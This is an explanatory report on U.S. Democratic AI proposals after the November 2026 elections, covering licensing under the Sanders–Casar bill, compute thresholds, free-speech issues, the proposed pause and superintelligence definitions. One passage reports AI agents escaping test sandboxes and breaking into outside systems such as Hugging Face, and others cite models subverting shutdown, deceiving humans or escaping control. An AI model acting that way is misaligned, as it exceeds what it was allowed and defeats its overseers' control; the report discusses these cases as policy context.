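# What Democrats proposed on AI after the November 2026 elections: licenses, kill switches, age checks, deepfake penalties and federal oversight

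## What was proposed, by whom and when

Democrats won control of both chambers of the U.S. Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Within days, Democratic members and members-elect named artificial intelligence (AI) as an early priority. Proposals from them and their allies include federal licenses for companies that build the most advanced AI, a legal duty to keep a way to shut such systems down (a "kill switch"), safety tests before release, age checks on chatbots, penalties for deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of real people) and a federal body to supervise the industry. Most of these ideas predate the election. They come from different people, including some Republicans, and do not form a joint program.

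Passing any of these proposals would be a change in policy. The outgoing Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. President Donald Trump, a Republican whose term runs to January 2029, has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules.

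### The election and the weeks after it

By December 4 the Democrats had won 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 87 more than the Republicans. No party has had a House majority that large since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Louisiana voters will fill the two remaining seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

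Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They reached that number on November 17, when the Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, pointed out that the count includes two senators who only caucus with the party. One is Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who co-wrote the licensing bill.

The 120th Congress meets on January 3, 2027. AI is high on its list, but ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports that House leaders are starting with health care and an end to the war with Iran.

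Even so, individual Democrats acted quickly. In the week of the election, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said AI executives should testify under oath. On November 5, Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely Senate majority leader, listed protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs among his priorities. Technology shares fell sharply the same day. Claims Journal attributed the fall partly to fear that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts that the industry's enormous spending would pay off.

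Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative and one of the Democrats' leading voices on AI policy, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. A Reuters poll published in October offers some support for this. Most voters said that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations.

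But much of the anger in the campaign was about data centers, the large, power-hungry buildings that house AI computers. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described how, by August, local opposition had candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects their own leaders had courted. The winners' speeches also emphasized data centers. "I do not work for data centers," said Sherrod Brown, the senator-elect from Ohio, in a clip included in Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026). Some candidates also complained about deepfakes. These complaints do not show that voters wanted AI developers to be licensed, and a general wish for new rules leaves open which rules voters would accept.

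### Terms that the bills depend on

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed cutoff, and each bill sets a different one.

**Training compute**, a common measure, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros). Developers can calculate it in advance, which makes it convenient for a law. But it measures ability only indirectly, because better methods let later models do the same things with less computation.

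**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and large enough computers can run the model.

An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download. This matters for regulation because a company can switch off a model on its own machines but cannot recall copies that other people have saved. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models.

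### How the proposals built up during 2026

House Democrats began the year with a new commission on AI policy, whose co-chairs included Ted Lieu of California and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, that the commission's leaders had deep ties to large technology companies. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described the dispute as part of a choice between a populist line on jobs, billionaires and data centers and one friendlier to innovation.

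By early June, Democrats were introducing many AI bills. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) listed recent proposals from Senators Mark Kelly, Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin, and one from Adam Schiff of California that would require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons. PYMNTS attributed much of this activity to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centers and a public fund that would buy large stakes in AI companies.

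An incident in July did the most to turn attention to the models themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a cybersecurity evaluation in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. An AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) escaped and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was running on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 and said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation, according to the chronology in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of another technology company, Modal. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed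 that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Because these incidents happened during testing, they are better evidence about how developers contain AI than about how their commercial products behave. A law that applies only when a model is released could also miss this kind of accident.

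Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced one of the main bills, on testing, on July 21. Lieu introduced another, the kill-switch bill, on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Bills usually take longer than a week to draft, so the break-in probably sped up work already under way. Also in July, three Democrats, including Trahan, and three Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of frontier AI.

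Democrats could not compel anyone to answer their questions. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of August 24, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, could arrange that. In October Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking them to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend.

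### Bills, platforms and statements

As of December 5, 2026, some of the main proposals were bills before Congress, others were campaign promises by people who had not yet taken office, and a few were public statements by sitting members.

| Proposer | Instrument | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bills** | | | |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) | Bill requiring a federal license, or "charter", to build or sell advanced AI | 2026, before the election | Introduced, not passed |
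| Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | July 23, 2026 | Introduced, not passed |
| Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) | Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, on testing and incident reports | July 21, 2026 | Introduced, not passed |
| **Platforms** | | | |
| Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat, Michigan) | Independent agency to oversee AI, with power to police companies | 2026 campaign | Campaign promise |
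| Reps.-elect Scott Wiener (California), Manny Rutinel (Colorado) and Christina Bohannan (Iowa), all Democrats | AI policies in their campaign platforms | 2026 campaign | Campaign promises |
| **Statements** | | | |
| Rep. Yassamin Ansari (Democrat, Arizona) | Call for a pause on advanced AI | November 2026 | Public statement |
| Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) | Promise of hearings and guardrails | November 2026 | Public statement; hearings possible from January |

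Reclaim The Net, a campaigning site that opposes the measures, listed licenses, kill switches, age checks, deepfake penalties and federal oversight together as the Democrats' demands. The main items on the list are real. The kill-switch bill is on the congressional record, and Reuters independently reported El-Sayed's call for an agency. Grouping the five as the party's demands is more doubtful. When Reuters asked lawmakers, aides and advocates after the election what Democrats planned to introduce, they described bills on electricity costs, independent testing of advanced AI, and AI companies' liability for harm. Apart from El-Sayed's agency, none of the five measures appears in that report. Reclaim The Net's list also omits data centers, which Schumer himself had chosen to raise.

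Some of the five proposals also have backers who are not Democrats. Sanders, the best-known name on the licensing bill, is not a member of the party, and Moran's name is on the kill-switch bill. In July, two Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis and John Barrasso of Wyoming, joined two Democrats to introduce the Digital Age Assurance Act, an age-check bill that would have operating systems ask users their age and pass a signal to apps and websites.

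Democrats also disagree about how far to go. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some wanted compromise and others wanted sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. On November 20, after the party's election win, Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI (a special panel for a single subject), according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

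The reason for acting is less disputed. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked the party's plans to the speed of AI development, to models that solve complex problems on their own, and to the summer's unauthorized cyberattacks.

### Why the bills must start again in January

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber. The committee may also do nothing, and most bills end there. If one chamber passes a bill, the other has to pass the same text. In the Senate, opponents can usually delay a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

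In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee voted 40–0 to send the AI Tax Integrity Act to the full House. The bills from Lieu and Warner had no such vote that month. Lau and colleagues recorded them only as introduced, which is a very early step in the legislative process.

Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by its end lapse. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. It could in theory still pass any of the pending AI bills in December, but Republicans control both chambers until the term ends and have shown little interest in restricting the industry. After January 3, the sponsors of H.R. 9917 and S. 5061 will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and sign up co-sponsors again. They can also change the text, so the 2026 versions are only a guide to what Congress will consider in 2027.

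Some bills will also need a new sponsor. In July, Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill to protect minors who use companion chatbots. Husted then lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, so Kim will need another Republican to reintroduce the bill with support from both parties.

Newly elected members El-Sayed, Wiener, Rutinel and Bohannan cannot introduce bills until they take office. Trahan already has a seat, and her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she plans to push legislation requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and separate legislation on company liability.

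Democrats will take over the committees when the new Congress begins. Their chairs will choose which bills get a hearing and will be able to compel testimony from the executives they could only write to in 2026. Lieu's promise of hearings is therefore the one proposal that Democrats can carry out without Republican votes or the president's signature.

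## Licenses to build advanced AI

Only Congress can create a license. The main bill that would do so is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538), which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms people and pause the development of advanced AI while a new federal department writes safety rules. After the pause, companies would need a license, or charter, to resume building the systems it had stopped.

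Today a company needs no federal license to train or sell an AI model. Supporters of the bill argue that self-regulation has failed. In a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to stop or delay work if their technology outran their ability to keep it safe. It accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. Casar said in the same release that AI is less regulated than a food truck. He later told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

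### How a charter would work

According to the bill's section-by-section summary, any company that builds or sells an AI system made with at least 10^25 computing operations would need a charter, as Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. Because the requirement covers sellers, a cloud provider that trains nothing but rents out another developer's model would seem to need a charter too.

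A company would submit a plan to the department before developing or training a model. The plan's contents would depend on rules that the department would write with technical advice from a new board. To be useful, the plan would have to cover at least the size of the training run, the abilities the company expects the model to have, and how the company plans to contain the model during testing.

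Supervision would continue while the company builds the system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on September 3, assigns the new agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle" and to supervise the removal of those capabilities. They include the ability to subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. Officials would need to run unreleased models, question the staff who train them and enter the buildings where the work takes place, because published documents would not be enough for this work.

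This early access is the part of the charter most relevant to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. But to prevent it, an inspector would have had to notice that the test environment was not properly sealed, which OpenAI's own staff had missed.

The company would need the department's final approval before releasing the system to the public. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also reported that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Because Roll Call's account ties this final approval to public deployment, a company waiting for it might still be able to use the model internally, subject to the department's monitoring.

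Some systems could never get approval. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counted six of these. Any one of them would make a system illegal to develop, own, fund or deploy, even internally. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, is hostile to the bill, but its objection relies on the sponsors' own statement, made when they announced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI."

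If the sponsors are right about today's models, the department would have to refuse a charter for the systems that prompted the bill. It could license only models that used a lot of computation but are no longer the best. To license anything near the frontier, officials would have to read "automate" narrowly, perhaps as doing research with no human involvement. The sponsors could avoid the problem by defining the word when they reintroduce the bill.

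### Losing the charter

Under Sanders and Casar's summary, companies that violate or try to get around the pauses and prohibitions could face the "corporate death penalty," and individuals could face prison. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the corporate penalty as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

"Charter" in that explanation appears to mean the document that creates a corporation, which in the United States usually comes from a state government. The AI charter would be a separate federal permission. If Google lost its AI charter, it could no longer build or sell advanced models, but it could still sell advertising. If a court dissolved Google, the advertising business would end too.

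Such a harsh penalty may be hard to use. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors have since been wary of charges that could destroy a large company. AI companies might reasonably expect the same caution, which would weaken the threat. The department would probably do better with smaller penalties that it was willing to impose, such as daily fines or the suspension of a single model.

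It is also unclear what would happen to a dissolved company's property. In early September, before the sponsors had released the text, The Daily Wire reported that Sanders's office had not explained how the penalty would work or whether the government would liquidate a company's assets. The answer matters for safety because an ordinary liquidation would sell the assets, including the weights of the model that had caused the trouble, to the highest bidder. The government could seize the weights instead, but it would then hold a dangerous system. Destroying them would remove the danger only if no other copies existed. The company could demand due process under the Fifth Amendment before it lost any property.

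### Which models cross the line

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

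Three well-known models show how the estimate works, two from Meta's Llama family and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Charter needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

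DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An official who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly require a charter. The department would have to specify in its rules which parameters to count.

All three models date from 2024, so a 10^25 threshold covers more than the most powerful AI of 2026. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that there would be 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. A department that opened in 2027 or 2028 could therefore face a hundred or more systems, many of them old by then.

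Training a model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is also fairly cheap. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $14 million. Staff, data and failed experiments add a great deal, but a well-funded startup could pay the total. As computing gets cheaper, more such companies will need charters for models that are no longer unusual.

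Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, it would fall eightfold in two years. A developer could then match Llama 3.1 405B with about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what would require a charter. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months, but the computation needed is clearly falling.

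A fixed threshold would thus catch more and more ordinary models while missing some increasingly capable ones. It would also ignore the computation a model uses after training, even though many recent models improve their answers by working through a problem at length before they reply.

Even so, the sponsors would have trouble replacing the compute threshold entirely, because the bill requires a plan before development and nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. They could add a test of abilities, so that a capable model below the threshold would still need a charter and a harmless one above it would not.

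### Who could move the line

These problems would be easier to manage if the secretary, who heads the department, could change the number. Stan's account of the summary gives it as 10^25 and mentions no power to adjust it. If the final law fixed the number without giving the secretary that power, changing it would take another act of Congress. Reinterpreting the law would not help the department much, because a number leaves little to interpret, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

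Another bill, S. 2938, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for a federal testing program. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to the bill-summary site Congress Docket. That requirement would keep an official from quietly extending the law to small developers, or from raising the threshold to exempt a favored company. But approval would be slow, and AI training methods can change a good deal in the time Congress takes to vote.

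The European Union's AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^25, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than that poses "systemic risk." The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval before release. It can also argue that its model does not pose that level of risk, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. A crude threshold is less of a problem in the EU than it would be in the United States under the Sanders–Casar bill, because a European developer that exceeds it takes on extra duties but can keep working.

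The California and New York laws on frontier AI set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the proposed federal threshold, and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get a license. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, would need a federal charter and falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk, but it does not count as a frontier model in California. The sponsors have attached the strictest requirement to the lower of the two thresholds in use. Raising theirs to 10^26 would sharply cut the department's workload, but more capable models would escape the charter requirement as training methods improve.

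### Free speech

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning any rule that requires government permission to publish. Critics of AI licensing argue that software is speech, so requiring a license to release it is a prior restraint. Some case law supports them, most of it from disputes over encryption in the 1990s.

At that time the government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon and required a license to export it, which could include posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion and allowed too little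 court review. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide.

A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. A third court applied similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It upheld an order against a website that posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function, not its ideas.

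The last two cases favor the charter. Its supporters can argue that the government would be regulating what a system can do, such as break into computers, regardless of its developers' opinions. Model weights also have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. People write source code, and they read it to learn how a program works. Nobody writes weights by hand, and a researcher cannot read an argument in a file of 405 billion numbers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to treat even a chatbot's words as protected speech.

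A court could uphold the charter for training a model in a data center and selling access to it, but strike it down for publishing weights or research code for anyone to study. The first looks like ordinary business conduct, which the government routinely licenses, while the second looks much more like Bernstein's case.

The bill could lower the risk by borrowing protections from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because a censor could delay a film indefinitely. The Court required a short deadline, a quick court decision and for the censor to prove its case. A charter with those protections would be easier to defend, but the department would have less time to study each model.

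### Models that anyone can download

A charter works best when the company that holds it also controls the model. Withdrawing approval from an open-weight model after release would change little, so the department would have to be confident about it beforehand. Officials would probably approve fewer of these models, even without a rule against them.

S. 2938 explicitly counts releasing a model as open source as deploying it, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Anyone who deploys an advanced system without complying with the testing program faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. A large company could budget for compliance, but a university group or a loose team of volunteers could not risk a mistake that led to such a fine.

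The charter would also have trouble reaching the Chinese models that July's open letter mentioned. A developer in Beijing has no reason to apply for an American license. An American company that sells access to that developer's model would probably need one, but it might lack the training records the department wants. People could still download the weights from servers abroad. The worst case for American developers would be waiting for approval while customers ran a foreign model that nobody in Washington had examined.

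Supporters can reply that developers should take more care before releasing a model because it can't be recalled. Publishing a model that could help someone design a biological weapon would be a permanent mistake. This argument is strong for the few models with such abilities, but much weaker for an open model from 2024 that has already been widely copied and exceeds the licensing threshold only because training methods were less efficient then.

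The law would also need a rule for people who adapt an open model. Suppose a hospital takes a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and trains it a little further on medical records. Training the finished system took more than 10^25 operations, though the hospital contributed almost none of them. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Without a similar rule, many ordinary businesses could need a charter.

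### Protection for the biggest companies

Economists have long warned that licenses can protect established companies from competition. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason and end up shaping it, a problem known as regulatory capture. A large AI company has lawyers and safety staff to prepare a charter application and enough money to wait for a decision, while a startup may run out of cash before it gets one.

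The history of AI licensing adds to the suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license AI above a certain level of ability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke the rules. Critics accused him of trying to shut out competitors. According to Cappelletti, Altman is still among the industry leaders asking for more government oversight, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. But supporting oversight doesn't necessarily mean supporting this bill. A company looking for protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for it, because the pause would stop the leading companies' most valuable work and the ban could make their best products illegal.

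The risk of capture would grow once the pause had ended and a few companies held charters. Those companies would know the department's staff and would have helped set the standards for newcomers. The bill's advisory board of AI experts is supposed to give independent advice, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for these companies or used to. Limits on board members' financial ties to the industry would help.

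S. 5616, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, combined concern about extreme risks from AI with a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants." Such a statement does nothing by itself, and lower fees and firm deadlines for small applicants would do more. The 10^25 threshold also offers some protection, because a company that stays below it needs no charter. But a startup can now afford to cross it, and the cost is still falling, so that protection will shrink every year.

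### What drug approval suggests

The licensing of new drugs follows similar steps, so it is a way to test Casar's comparison with other industries. A drug company first sends its plan for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and must wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trials. The company then tests the drug in three phases, usually over six years or more. If the results are good, it applies for permission to sell the drug. The FDA can inspect the factory and can later withdraw its approval if the drug proves dangerous.

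The final review is the quicker part of drug approval. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a novel drug within ten months of accepting it for review, or within six if the drug promises a major improvement. Acceptance itself takes up to 60 days, so the usual wait is about a year, or eight months for the faster reviews. AI companies often replace their leading models sooner than that, so a model that waited a year for approval could be out of date by the time it went on sale.

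Requiring prior approval has prevented serious harm. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most in countries that had allowed its sale. But regulators can also approve harmful drugs. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

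The FDA can judge whether a drug works by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not, using methods settled over decades of practice. A future Department of AI would have no comparable trial to determine whether an AI system would deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon. It would have to develop its standards while applying them. For the first few years, its approvals would depend heavily on the judgment of individual reviewers, which is what courts disliked about the encryption rules.

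Losing an approval also does less harm to a drug company, which can no longer sell that drug but keeps its other products and its factories. The FDA can therefore act against one product without putting the whole company out of business. A charter that the department could suspend for one model at a time would work in much the same way.

The department would also need a large staff. In 2024 the FDA's drug center employed more than 5,000 people and approved 50 novel drugs, alongside its work on generics and medicines already on sale. Drug reviews became much faster in the 1990s, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire reviewers with the money. Fees could pay for AI reviewers too, but the department would have to recruit from a small group of specialists, and AI companies offer them several times a federal salary.

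New agencies also take time to open, especially when one party opposes them. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later without a director because Senate Republicans had refused to confirm one, and it could not supervise lenders other than banks until President Barack Obama installed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away. A Department of AI could meet the same resistance if the president did not want to nominate a secretary or Congress did not want to pay for the staff. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, blocking the department would not free the industry from regulation, because the pause on advanced AI ends only when the department is fully staffed and has issued its rules. No company could get a charter until then.

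## The pause on advanced AI and the ban on superintelligence

The pause would begin as soon as the Sanders–Casar bill became law. It would cover the same systems as the charter and last until the new department was staffed and had set its rules, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. Companies could keep improving smaller models, and it seems that a pause on development alone would not take existing products off the market. The ban might, because it also covers systems that people already own and use.

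### How long the pause could last

New federal departments have usually opened sooner than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created from scratch.

| Body | Law signed | Opened | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | October 1966 | April 1967 | 5½ months |
| Department of Energy | August 1977 | October 1977 | 2 months |
| Department of Education | October 1979 | May 1980 | 6½ months |
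| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | January 2003 | 2 months |
| CFPB | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months |

The four departments opened quickly because they took over offices that already had staff. Homeland Security alone absorbed 22 agencies. A Department of AI would have much less to take over, so the CFPB is probably the better guide to how quickly it could open.

Writing rules takes longer than opening an office. An agency normally publishes a draft, collects public comments, answers the important ones and then issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that 16 major rules it studied had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The CFPB issued its main mortgage rule in January 2013, two and a half years after Congress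 passed the law behind it.

Regulators can move faster when they have something to copy. In September 1966 Congress told officials to issue car safety standards by the end of the following January and to base them on existing standards, and the officials met the deadline. A Department of AI could similarly adopt parts of the EU's code of practice for AI developers as temporary rules.

The pause would last about two to five years if the department took six to 12 months to open and then a year and a half to four years to write the rules. That assumes a president who wants the department to work. A president who opposed the pause would have a reason to open the department quickly and issue weak rules, since that would end the pause.

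The condition that the department be "fully staffed" could also cause trouble. Almost every federal agency has vacancies, so a court that read the phrase literally might never let the pause end. The sponsors could fix this by specifying how many employees the department needs, or by ending the pause on a set date unless Congress voted to extend it.

AI would keep improving during the pause. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would fall about 13-fold over a 30-month pause. A developer that stayed just under 10^25 operations could then match a model that would have needed about 1.3 × 10^26 at the start. The low and high ends of their range give gains of fourfold and 64-fold. The actual gain would probably be toward the lower end, because researchers find some of these improvements by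 running large experiments, which the pause would prohibit.

Companies could also keep buying chips during the pause and might train much larger models as soon as it ended. The department would then have to judge a sudden jump in ability with rules it had never used. Raising the computation limit in steps would reduce that risk.

### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on September 23 defines it as a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 has a third definition, which the bill-tracking site Legisletter describes in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

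| Version | Ability compared with people | Further test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3 summary | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | Or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the U.S. government | Permanent ban |
| September 23 bill | Exceeds them in most domains or tasks | Or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
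| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds them across most domains | And can work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Federal assessment |

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the summary came out. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The term usually means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. If Astra does qualify, the September 3 wording would have banned it on its first day, while the September 23 wording would allow it until it surpassed people.

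Brockman was also promoting a product, so a measurement is more useful. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals and a model do the same tasks, and other experts compare the results without knowing which is which. The experts rated the work of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, at least as good as the professional's in about 71% of comparisons and clearly better in about half. On these tasks, GPT-5.2 would easily pass a test of matching or exceeding people, but would be borderline if it had to exceed them in most tasks.

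The newer models are stronger, so the narrower wording may protect them only briefly, if at all. But GDPval's tasks are self-contained pieces of office work, with the instructions and files supplied, and a company could argue that most human thinking happens in longer and messier projects. The department would have to decide what counts as a domain and how to tell when a model had won "most" of them.

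It would also have to decide which people to compare a model with. A system might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to either person's ability, and systems might reach the legal threshold years earlier under one reading than the other.

The second half of the definition covers dangerous systems, whatever their general ability. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a critical post on his technology blog, argued that a narrow model that could design a pathogen might qualify even if it was bad at everything else. That reading seems to stretch the text, because the system must be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and designing a pathogen is only one step. But such a model would probably be illegal anyway under the bill's list of precursor characteristics.

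### The precursor characteristics

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Its list of six includes automating AI research, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call. Reason reports that the list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

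Weapons design has the clearest connection to mass harm. The bill uses the word "uplift," which in AI safety means how much more a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. These safeguards block dangerous answers but leave the knowledge in the model. The department would have to decide early on whether a model with such safeguards still "displays" the trait. If it does, companies would have to remove the knowledge itself, which is difficult to do without making the model worse at ordinary biology.

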